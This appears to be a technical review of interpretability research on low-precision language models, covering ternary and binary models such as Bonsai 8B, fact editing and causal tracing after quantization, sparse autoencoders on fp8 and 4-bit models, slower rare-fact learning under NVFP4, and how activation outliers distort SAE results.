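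*Sparse-BitNet* reports that requiring some weights to be zero harms ternary models less than 16-bit ones. The team trained models from scratch with at least two zeros in every block of eight weights. In the smallest models (0.5 billion parameters), this requirement raised perplexity by 0.32 in the ternary version and 1.20 in the 16-bit version. Most of this advantage may arise because ternary models already have many zeros. If 42.3% of the weights are zero and scattered at random, 92% of blocks already meet the requirement. The sparse ternary model was still worse than the sparse 16-bit one, with a perplexity of 26.31 against 23.11.

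In TernaryLM, Nargund and Shukla interpret the extra zeros in the middle layers as a sign that those layers tolerate low precision better, but they didn't test this by changing the precision of only some layers. Binary models have no zero weights to benefit from. The model card for Prism ML's Bonsai 8B, *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit*, describes one-bit weights throughout the network, so each neuron takes input from every channel.

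### Does Bonsai 8B lack stages of processing?

Divinci AI's argument that low-bit training dissolves a network's structure goes beyond the singular values discussed in the last section. Divinci AI says that full-precision transformers process text in four stages. In an early layer, the attention heads all converge on features of position and tokenization. About 20% to 25% of the way through the network, a layer identifies the subject area. Around the halfway point, the model selects a particular entity, such as Paris, and in the last 10% of layers it finalizes a prediction.

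Divinci AI reports three or four stages for full-precision models and only one for Bonsai 8B. *When the Circuit Dissolves* explains what each stage is supposed to do, but it gives no rule for deciding how many stages a model has. The company says three runs with different random seeds all found four stages in Gemma 4 E2B. This shows that the count is repeatable on that model but doesn't establish that it measures something real.

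The count may also depend on the singular values. The company's viewer shows the top 64 directions of each layer, coloured by stage. They form clear bands in Qwen3-8B and a uniform cloud in Bonsai. But Bonsai's top 64 directions are barely stronger than the next 64. If the count also uses only the top 64, it could miss stages present in the rest of the matrix.

Bonsai is also a poor test of native training because it is a converted model. BitNet would be a better test, but Divinci AI had not measured its stages when the post appeared, because the company's software couldn't load the model. In July 2026, the company still listed that work as pending. No independent group seems to have repeated the stage count on any low-bit model.

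Another experiment suggests that Bonsai's layers are far from interchangeable. In *Bankai*, Saravanan (2026) flipped every sign in one layer's MLP at a time and measured the effect on the logit gap for eight prompts. The logit gap is the model's score for a correct token minus its score for a wrong one.

| Layers of Bonsai 8B (numbered from 0) | Average change in the logit gap |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.2–7.2 |
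| 17–21 | 0.7–1.6 |
| 34 | 9.0 |
| 35 | 3.2 |

This result doesn't confirm the four stages, and it comes from only eight prompts. Flipping every sign is also an odd way to disable an MLP, because the sign changes in two of its three matrices cancel out. But layer 34 is several times as sensitive as the middle layers, which wouldn't be the case if every layer contributed about equally to everything.

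### Why did the edits fail?

Divinci AI's second claim is that facts can't be edited in Bonsai. To judge that claim, we need to know how well the company's editing method works on ordinary models. Divinci AI's *Deleting Paris from a Language Model* describes an edit to Gemma 4 E2B. The company looked for the direction most active when the model links Paris with "capital", then removed that direction from a weight matrix in layer 27. If the direction is (1, 0), for example, the edited matrix gives the same output for the input (3, 2) as for (0, 2).

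According to the post, this deleted the fact that Paris is the capital of France. But the post doesn't give the model's new answer to "The capital of France is". For that prompt, it shows only that the deleted direction is no longer among the 25 most active ones, which follows automatically from deleting it. The post does give the model's answers to three other prompts, which didn't change.

The test of side effects is weak too. The tokens most closely associated with the direction are "capital", its French and German translations, and "Seoul", so the direction seems to represent capitals in general. The obvious check is to ask the model for other countries' capitals, but the closest prompt in the post is the reverse question, which country Seoul is the capital of.

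Divinci AI says the same procedure fails on Bonsai because there is no concentrated feature to remove. It adds in *When the Circuit Dissolves* that the remaining weights "immediately compensate". The weights don't change after an edit, so this can only mean that other weights already carried the same information. Neither post gives figures for the failed edits.

A simpler possible explanation is that rounding undid the edit. Suppose a row of Bonsai's weights is 4,096 values of +1 or −1, and the entries of the direction to remove all have equal magnitude. If the cosine between them is 0.5, removing the direction changes a weight of 1 to 0.5 where the signs agree and to 1.5 where they differ. Rounding to the nearest sign turns both back into 1, so the edit disappears. This explanation fails if the company kept the edited weights in higher precision, but it doesn't say whether it did. Without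 that detail, the result could be due to the number format rather than to where Bonsai stores facts.

Divinci AI has promised a paper on the subject, *Constellation Edits*, which it described as a draft awaiting more runs. The paper was still a draft in July 2026 and doesn't seem to have come out since. The company's description of it also says that *activation-space* edits fail in 1-bit models, while the blog posts describe edits to weights. One kind of edit could fail in a network where the other works.

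Editing is unreliable at full precision as well. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, the best-known method, which changes one MLP matrix so that the last token of a subject, such as "Canada", leads to a new fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that such edits often don't carry over to related statements. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still called Rome the capital of Italy. After another that changed "dentist" to "lawyer", it still recommended a dentist for "odontalgia", another word for toothache. A failed edit on a 1-bit model is therefore weak evidence that low precision is the cause, unless the same edit passes the same test on a full-precision counterpart.

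### Can flipping a few neurons change a binary model?

Saravanan also tried to improve Bonsai by flipping the signs of its weights. Each change flips a row of 4,096 weights belonging to one neuron. If the row controls the neuron's gate, a gate input of 3 becomes −3. The gate's value then drops from 2.86 to −0.14 under the activation function Bonsai inherits from Qwen3, which nearly switches the neuron off. A search program tried one row at a time and kept a flip if it raised the scores of correct answers without lowering the scores on a few unrelated facts.

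Seventy flips were enough to correct two calculus answers, including the derivative of x⁴ + 3x². But on 90 new variations of the training problems, they corrected 2 answers and spoiled 5. Saravanan repeated the search with 60 training problems instead of 6. The resulting 93 flips raised the score on 30 unseen problems from 13 to 17 without spoiling any correct answers. This is encouraging but could be chance, since four changes would all go the same way one time in eight if flips were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer.

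The flips covered only 0.007% of the MLP weights, but that doesn't show that calculus is stored in those 93 neurons. The search kept any flip that moved the scores, and the scores for the capitals of France and Japan also rose. Separate sets of flips for arithmetic and calculus shared no rows but still interfered with each other. The arithmetic set lowered the logit gap on a derivative problem from +0.29 to −1.59.

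By contrast, 500,000 random flips scattered over Bonsai's MLPs barely changed its perplexity. This was a very mild test, because it changed only about one weight in 11,000. Most neurons' input rows stayed exactly the same, and a row of 4,096 weights with one flip still has a cosine similarity of 0.9995 with the original. The result is therefore weak evidence for the massive redundancy that Saravanan infers from it.

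A larger follow-up, *Neagari* (Benjamin, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected 2,252 changes that improved the average logit gap on various tasks, but only one of them changed any of the model's top predictions. Applied together, the changes had no statistically significant effect on four benchmarks. Benjamin then searched for changes that would make a 1.7-billion-parameter Bonsai model extract the requested text from two documents instead of copying too much. The search succeeded on both, but the changes corrected only 6 of 78 similar prompts that the original model got wrong by copying. All 6 were about law or medicine, like the two training prompts.

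A small set of neurons can change a binary model's answer to a prompt, but neither project found a set that controls a general skill. Full-precision models may be no different, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make Llama 3.1 8B get one fact wrong. Nobody seems to have run either search on Qwen3-8B for comparison.

### Where do facts go when a model is rounded?

The best evidence on whether facts can still be located comes from causal tracing in models rounded after training. Zhou and colleagues picked 2,116 facts that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly at 16 bits but got wrong after GPTQ rounding to 4 bits. They copied one activation at a time from the 16-bit model into the 4-bit one and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

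The largest gains came from early layers, at the last token of the subject ("France" in "The capital of France is"). The next experiment zeroed activations to find which ones each model needed. The same token and layers mattered most at 16 and 4 bits, so the facts were still stored in the same place, though rounding had weakened them.

At 2 bits, neither test found a clear location, and supplying the correct activation for the subject didn't help. The 2-bit model answered none of the questions correctly, so there was no working recall to trace. These failures therefore aren't evidence that low-bit models in general have nothing to locate. BitNet and Bonsai do answer factual questions, and the 2-bit result doesn't show how they do it.

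Zhou and colleagues also located some of the damage. When they rounded only the query and key matrices (which control where the model attends) to 4 bits, the model still got 90% of the 2,116 facts right, compared with 54% when they rounded only the value matrices. Keeping just the first two layers at 8 bits brought back 68% of the facts. Some of those would probably have returned under any slightly different rounding, because the team had selected facts that failed under one particular version. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the damage was spread much more evenly across the layers.

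Circuit discovery needs some adjustment when activations are rounded as well as weights. Attribution patching uses gradients to quickly estimate how much each attention head matters, but the gradient of rounding is almost always zero. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) solves this in Qwen3-4B with the straight-through estimator, as BitNet does in training. The estimates matched exact patching when only one layer was quantized and the change was small. BitNet rounds its activations in every layer, so researchers should check the most important heads by exact patching.

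Other work also starts from models already trained in full precision. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) studies how knowledge editing interacts with compression, and *PAHQ* (2025) uses partly quantized inference to speed up circuit discovery. As with probes and SAEs, nobody seems to have published causal tracing, editing or circuit discovery on a natively ternary language model, so the nearest evidence is still Li's work on modular addition.

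Researchers could run the switch-training method of Gao and colleagues on a TriLM and the FloatLM of the same size, and compare the smallest circuits that reach the same task loss. It would be better to count neurons and attention channels than connections, because a TriLM with 42% of its weights at zero would have a circuit with 42% fewer connections than the FloatLM's even if both used the same units.

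## What do the tools find in models trained in fp8 and 4-bit arithmetic?

SAEs can find usable features in very large models trained partly in fp8 or 4-bit arithmetic. Goodfire trained SAEs on DeepSeek R1, whose base model was trained in fp8, and on Kimi K2 Thinking, which had 4-bit training at a late stage. Neither model has a full-precision version to compare it with, so this work can't show whether low precision harmed the models. Smaller controlled experiments suggest that 4-bit training makes a model slower to learn rare facts.

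### DeepSeek R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (April 2025) introduced two SAEs for R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire trained one SAE on R1's activations on its own reasoning dataset, and the other on activations on OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. Both SAEs are for layer 37 of the model's 61, according to the name of Goodfire's repository. Two days after the announcement, Goodfire replaced one of the files because the first upload was wrong.

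The features found in R1 include one for backtracking, one for division and one labelled "Answer Quickly". Goodfire strengthened the division feature while R1 worked on "What is 1024 times 2?" to make the model divide instead of multiply, and used "Answer Quickly" to shorten its reasoning about the meaning of life.

Steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning didn't work. Steering took effect only after R1's usual opening phrase, which is something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suspects that the model treats this phrase as part of the prompt, because more than 95% of R1's English reasoning starts with "Okay,". Tokens with unusually large activations normally appear at the very start of a response, but in R1 they appeared near the end of the phrase, which is consistent with Goodfire's explanation.

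Steering R1 very strongly with some features also returned it to its original behaviour, and it became incoherent only at even higher strengths. By contrast, if you keep turning up a feature for dogs in an ordinary model, it writes more and more about dogs until the text stops making sense. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that reasoning models learn to recover when something badly disturbs their activations.

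Neither quirk is evidence about fp8. Goodfire attributes both to R1's training as a reasoning model and hasn't studied either systematically. Linking them to precision would require comparing R1 with a similar reasoning model trained in 16 bits.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is mostly about engineering. At 100 tokens per second, collecting activations on 3 billion tokens would take about a year. Goodfire modified a fast inference server to process 14,000 tokens per second on an eight-GPU machine, which cut the collection time to about six hours on ten machines.

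The team saved the residual stream at one layer, which took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. The stream has 7,168 numbers per token, so each took about 1.5 bytes, more than the one byte an 8-bit format would need. The SAE was therefore trained on activations stored at higher precision than the model's 4-bit expert weights.

Goodfire used the resulting features to steer the model's reasoning as the model generated it. On the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire staff described switching a "Gen-Z slang" feature on and off across several layers without breaking the model's tool use. Goodfire's post doesn't report how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how often steering succeeds.

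### What could these SAEs miss?

Suppose a version of R1 trained in 16-bit arithmetic had 100,000 features, and R1 itself lacked 10,000 of them, mostly rare ones, because it was trained in fp8. An SAE with room for 50,000 features could fill its dictionary on either model, and every feature in it could be clear and steerable, so the loss would show up only if someone compared the two models.

So the R1 results show that SAEs can find features in a model trained in fp8, but they don't rule out a partial loss. Kimi K2 Thinking is weaker evidence about learning at low precision because its 4-bit stage came so late in training. It is more useful as evidence on whether a model with random-looking weights can still have usable features. Divinci AI reported nearly random singular values for Kimi K2, the model it was built from, yet Goodfire found features in Kimi K2 Thinking's activations that it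 could use for steering.

### Do 4-bit models learn rare facts more slowly?

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers from scratch in 16-bit arithmetic and in simulated NVFP4, on the same data in the same order. The data contained biographies of invented people, each with six facts, such as a birth city and an employer. They divided the people into nine equal groups and included each person's biography 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, depending on the group. After training, they gave each model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it continued with the right fact.

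They divided the number of exposures the 4-bit model needs to reach a given recall by the number the 16-bit model needs. If the 16-bit model recalls half of the facts it has seen 10 times, and the 4-bit model needs 15 exposures to do the same, the multiplier is 1.5. They averaged this multiplier over recall levels from 20% to 80%. The table gives the results for their main model size, with 95% intervals in brackets.

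| | Biographies only | Biographies mixed into web text |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposure multiplier | 1.32 (1.16–1.50) | 1.52 (1.35–1.71) |
| Multiplier when both models run in 16 bits after training | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | 1.30 (1.13–1.50) |
| Multiplier at equal validation loss | 1.25 (1.13–1.38) | 1.22 (1.10–1.36) |

The third row shows that most of the effect comes from training, not from rounding at inference. The last row compares the 4-bit model with an earlier checkpoint of the 16-bit model that had the same loss. That result is less certain because on web text, with both models running in 16 bits, the multiplier drops to 1.11 and its interval includes 1.

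Validation loss hides the problem because it gives frequent facts more weight. In the biography-only runs, people seen 256 times account for about half of the biographies, and both models know those people's facts well. When every fact counts equally, the 4-bit model's loss on the facts is 0.32 higher than the other model's. Weighting facts by how often they appear cuts the gap to 0.04.

The multiplier was 1.61 for MXFP4, the coarser 4-bit format, and 1.11 for fp8, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.22. The fp8 figure suggests that any similar loss in DeepSeek R1 is small, though DeepSeek's recipe uses finer scales and a much longer training run. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) also found that MXFP4 did worse than NVFP4 in trillion-token runs. Loss was about 2.5% above the 16-bit level with MXFP4 and 1.5% above it with NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4.

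Ternary training may do more harm than 4-bit training. Lu and Zhang cite a 2026 study by Paudel and Sheshappanavar in which ternary models stored far fewer facts than 16-bit ones, although their perplexity was only moderately higher. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the problem to a collapse in the output layer, which Lu and Zhang didn't see in their 4-bit models.

Lu and Zhang tested whether the 4-bit model had stored the missing facts but couldn't produce them. Accepting any answer among the model's top five lowered the multiplier only from 1.36 to 1.30 in the three runs they checked. Among facts the 16-bit model had seen 4 to 16 times, the logit lens could read 18% after the sixth of eight blocks, 49% after the seventh and 83% after the last. The 4-bit model's deficit varied too much between runs to assign to a layer. Linear probes on people's names stayed at chance for every model, including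 the 16-bit one, so they couldn't show whether the 4-bit model had stored the facts.

A researcher who finds no feature for an obscure person in a 4-bit model should therefore check whether the model has learned anything about that person. Lu and Zhang trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on at most a billion tokens, so it is unclear how much this matters in large models. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of NVFP4 recipes settled only late in trillion-token runs, so results from short runs may not hold in long ones.

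### How does rounding slow learning?

The multiplier was 1.18 when Lu and Zhang rounded only the forward pass and 1.13 when they rounded only the backward pass. The product, 1.33, is almost exactly the multiplier for rounding both. Rounding only the backward pass raised validation loss by 0.1%, so anyone watching the loss would have missed its effect.

They then trained in 16 bits and added random noise to the gradients, with the same size and block pattern as the rounding errors. The penalty was about the same, with a multiplier of 1.11, even though the noise averages to zero.

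Lu and Zhang trace this to Adam, the usual optimizer, which keeps a running average of each gradient's square and divides the update by the square root of that average. If the average is normally 1 and noise adds 0.44, Adam divides by √1.44 = 1.2, so each exposure to a fact moves the weight only about 83% as far as it would without the noise. A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller steps, but it would also amplify the noise in the update itself.

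To separate the two effects, they computed a clean and a noisy gradient at every step, with noise at twice the NVFP4 level. Using the noisy gradient only in the divisor gave a multiplier of 1.10, and this increase faded during training. Using it in the update as well gave 1.33. The noise in the update accounted for about two thirds of the total increase on a logarithmic scale, and its effect didn't fade. Raising the learning rate didn't help. The explanation covers only random errors, and full NVFP4 training also has errors that are consistently in one direction.

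Fixes that reduced the loss gap helped less with learning facts. In the biography runs, an adapted version of NVIDIA's published recipe closed 60% of the loss gap but removed only 42% of the extra exposures needed to learn the facts.

When a model switched from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training, it still showed 54% of the usual 4-bit deficit (interval 36% to 70%) on facts that first appeared after the switch. It learned those facts without 4-bit rounding, so its earlier 4-bit training must have left it worse at learning them. Lu and Zhang suggest that the circuits for recalling facts may form later under 4-bit training. They didn't look for those circuits, but their matched models would be a good place to do so.

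### Can an SAE itself learn in low precision?

Researchers can also save memory by training the SAE in fewer bits. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* by chanind-goodfire tested eleven recipes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, both run in 16 bits. The table shows some of the Gemma results.

| Part of SAE training in fewer bits | Error on sequence-start tokens (32-bit training = 1) |
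|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 0.99 |
| fp8 multiplications | 0.98–1.05 |
| 16-bit weights and Adam averages | 1.22 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer Adam averages, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer Adam averages, ordinary rounding | 23.5 |
| 16-bit weights, fp8 Adam averages | 65.7 |

The SAE's weights and multiplications can use low precision, but Adam's running averages need at least 16 bits or stochastic rounding. The test used the first token of each sequence, which was left out of the SAE's training and has activations about 14 times as large as usual in Gemma. No recipe did much worse than full precision on another group of left-out tokens, which had unusually small activations, so the problem comes from the inputs' large size, not just their unfamiliarity.

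A standard benchmark of 113 probing tasks did not detect the failure. Storing Adam's averages as 8-bit integers changed the AUC on Gemma by 0.003, less than the difference between random seeds. The benchmark did detect damage when the averages were stored in 4 bits.

SAEs that learn a threshold for each feature had a different problem. With the same settings, about 17 features per token were active after full-precision training and 70 when Adam's moving averages were stored in 8 bits. In a shorter follow-up run, rounding made the threshold updates about 13 times too small. The problem was not visible in the training loss.

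Someone who trains an SAE on a low-bit model using memory-saving methods could easily mistake faults like these for faults in the model. Comparisons across models should therefore use the same SAE recipe, preferably with full-precision optimizer averages. The memory-saving methods do make larger SAEs possible. With 8-bit averages and a method that recomputes some values instead of storing them, an SAE with just over a million features fits on one GPU alongside Gemma, while the full-precision version doesn't. The post shows that this SAE trains, but reports quality only for SAEs up to half that size.

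### Where do activation outliers come from?

The huge activations on first tokens are one kind of activation outlier. Another is the "hot channel", an entry in the activation vector that stays large on almost any text.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan et al., 2026) traces many outliers to attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. To ignore a token, it has to give that token a much lower score than another. With two tokens, a weight of 0.001 requires a score difference of about 7, and a weight of 0.00001 requires about 11.5. In the paper's Qwen3 model, the largest score rose from 4 to 10 during training. Many models send unwanted attention to the first token, where early MLP layers write very large values that attract it.

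The SwiGLU activation function, which multiplies two projections of the same input, is another source. If the projections' weights point in the same direction, doubling a large input roughly quadruples the output. Dong and colleagues found that the two sets of weights became more aligned during training.

Early in training, the largest values moved from channel to channel. Later they settled into a small, fixed set of hot channels.

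### Why do outliers hurt 4-bit training?

An outlier makes rounding coarser for every number that shares its scale, which in NVFP4 means the other 15 numbers in its block. The table shows how three numbers in a block are rounded when the block's largest value is 1.2 and when it is 60.

| Original | 4-bit, largest value 1.2 | 4-bit, largest value 60 | fp8, largest value 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.87 |
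| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.10 |

When a block contains an outlier of 60, the smallest nonzero 4-bit value is 5, and everything below 2.5 rounds to zero. The fp8 format has far more small values, so it represents the same block well.

The rotations described earlier can turn a block like (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Chen, Liu and colleagues found in *TetraJet-v2* (2026) that rotations helped in the backward pass but made training worse when used in the forward pass. For the forward pass, they measured which channels were largest over about 50 steps and kept the top 10% in fp8 or higher precision. They chose these channels about 1% of the way through training, but Dong and colleagues saw outliers still moving about a third of the way through. The best time to choose may therefore depend on the model.

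Dong and colleagues keep hot channels in 4 bits but correct their errors. Suppose a weight of 0.9 rounds to 1.0 and an activation of 50 rounds to 48. The product should be 45 but comes out as 48. Their patch stores the two errors, 0.1 and −2, and uses them to compute

48 − 0.1 × 48 − 1.0 × (−2) = 45.2

Only the product of the two errors remains. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, the full recipe reduced the loss gap with 16-bit training from 0.94% to about 0.58%. That model uses linear attention, which avoids the softmax step and already has milder outliers. The paper's benchmark scores are harder to trust. In one comparison, the 4-bit model averages 53.3 and its 16-bit counterpart 39.5, which suggests something went wrong with the 16-bit run.

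All these methods protect the arithmetic from outliers without removing them from the network. Suppressing outliers at the source requires changing the architecture, for example by normalising the query and key vectors or giving attention heads a dedicated place to put unwanted attention.

### How do outliers distort SAE results?

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten full-precision language models. In the models' middle layers, outliers put 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

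In GPT-2, for example, the main direction accounts for 97% of the variance. The SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly but misses about 14% of the remaining 3%, so it misses 0.03 × 0.14 ≈ 0.4% of the total, and the reported score is 99.6%. The gap between the two measures was widest in Qwen2.5 7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

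The tests of compressed models described earlier may have the same problem. For Google's newer SAEs, which cover Gemma 3, the unexplained share outside the main direction is typically about twice the reported figure.

Outliers also make it harder to identify important features. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

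This happens because there are many ways to build the same large vector. An SAE can write (10, 0) as 10 times (1, 0), or as 6.25 times (0.8, 0.6) plus 6.25 times (0.8, −0.6). The sideways parts cancel in the second version, so removing its first feature leaves (5, −3.75). The sideways error harms the model, which makes the feature look important. An SAE trained from another seed would settle on other directions. SAEs with a penalty on total strength largely avoid the problem, because the first version has a total strength of 10 and the second has 12.5.

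To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the main direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred with another seed rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of features recurred, so the seed problem mostly remains.

Outliers that hardly change from token to token can also leave SAE features permanently inactive. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this with γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it. If a new feature points away from a large average, no input can switch it on. With 100,000 test inputs, the predicted share of features that start out dead for this reason is

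Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero when γ is 1 and about 39% when it is 15, roughly the level in the protein model AlphaFold3. Subtracting the average activation fixes the problem. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tested, so this matters less here, unless low-bit training makes the constant offsets much larger.

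### Would fewer outliers make SAEs work better?

Nobody seems to have tested this on a low-bit language model, so the answer has to be inferred from full-precision models. The most likely benefit is a more trustworthy ranking of important features. In a middle layer of Pythia 1.4B, the main direction accounts for about 93% of the variance, and only 8% of the top 50 features recur with another seed. In the final layer, it accounts for 11%, and 96% of the top features recur. The layers differ in other ways too, but subtracting the main direction in the middle layer raises the share that recur there to 92%, which suggests that outliers cause the low recurrence.

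The features might improve much less. Subtracting the main direction reduced the remaining reconstruction error by a third in Qwen2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other language models tested. In DINOv2, a vision model, it reduced the unexplained share only from 34.3% to 33.3%.

A low-bit model would get these benefits only if its outliers were smaller. Patching hot channels or keeping them in higher precision leaves the outliers in the activations, where an SAE still has to reconstruct them. Testing whether networks learn smaller outliers under 4-bit training would require matched 4-bit and 16-bit models with the same architecture.

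If a low-bit model did have fewer outliers, its SAE scores could look worse. In DINOv2, adding registers, which are extra tokens for storing information, cut the main direction's share of the variance from 96% to about 4%. Suppose two language models differed this much, and an SAE reconstructed the main direction perfectly in both but missed 20% of the remaining variance. It would explain 99.2% of the variance in the model with outliers and 80.8% in the one without, even though it reconstructed the rest of the activations equally well in both.
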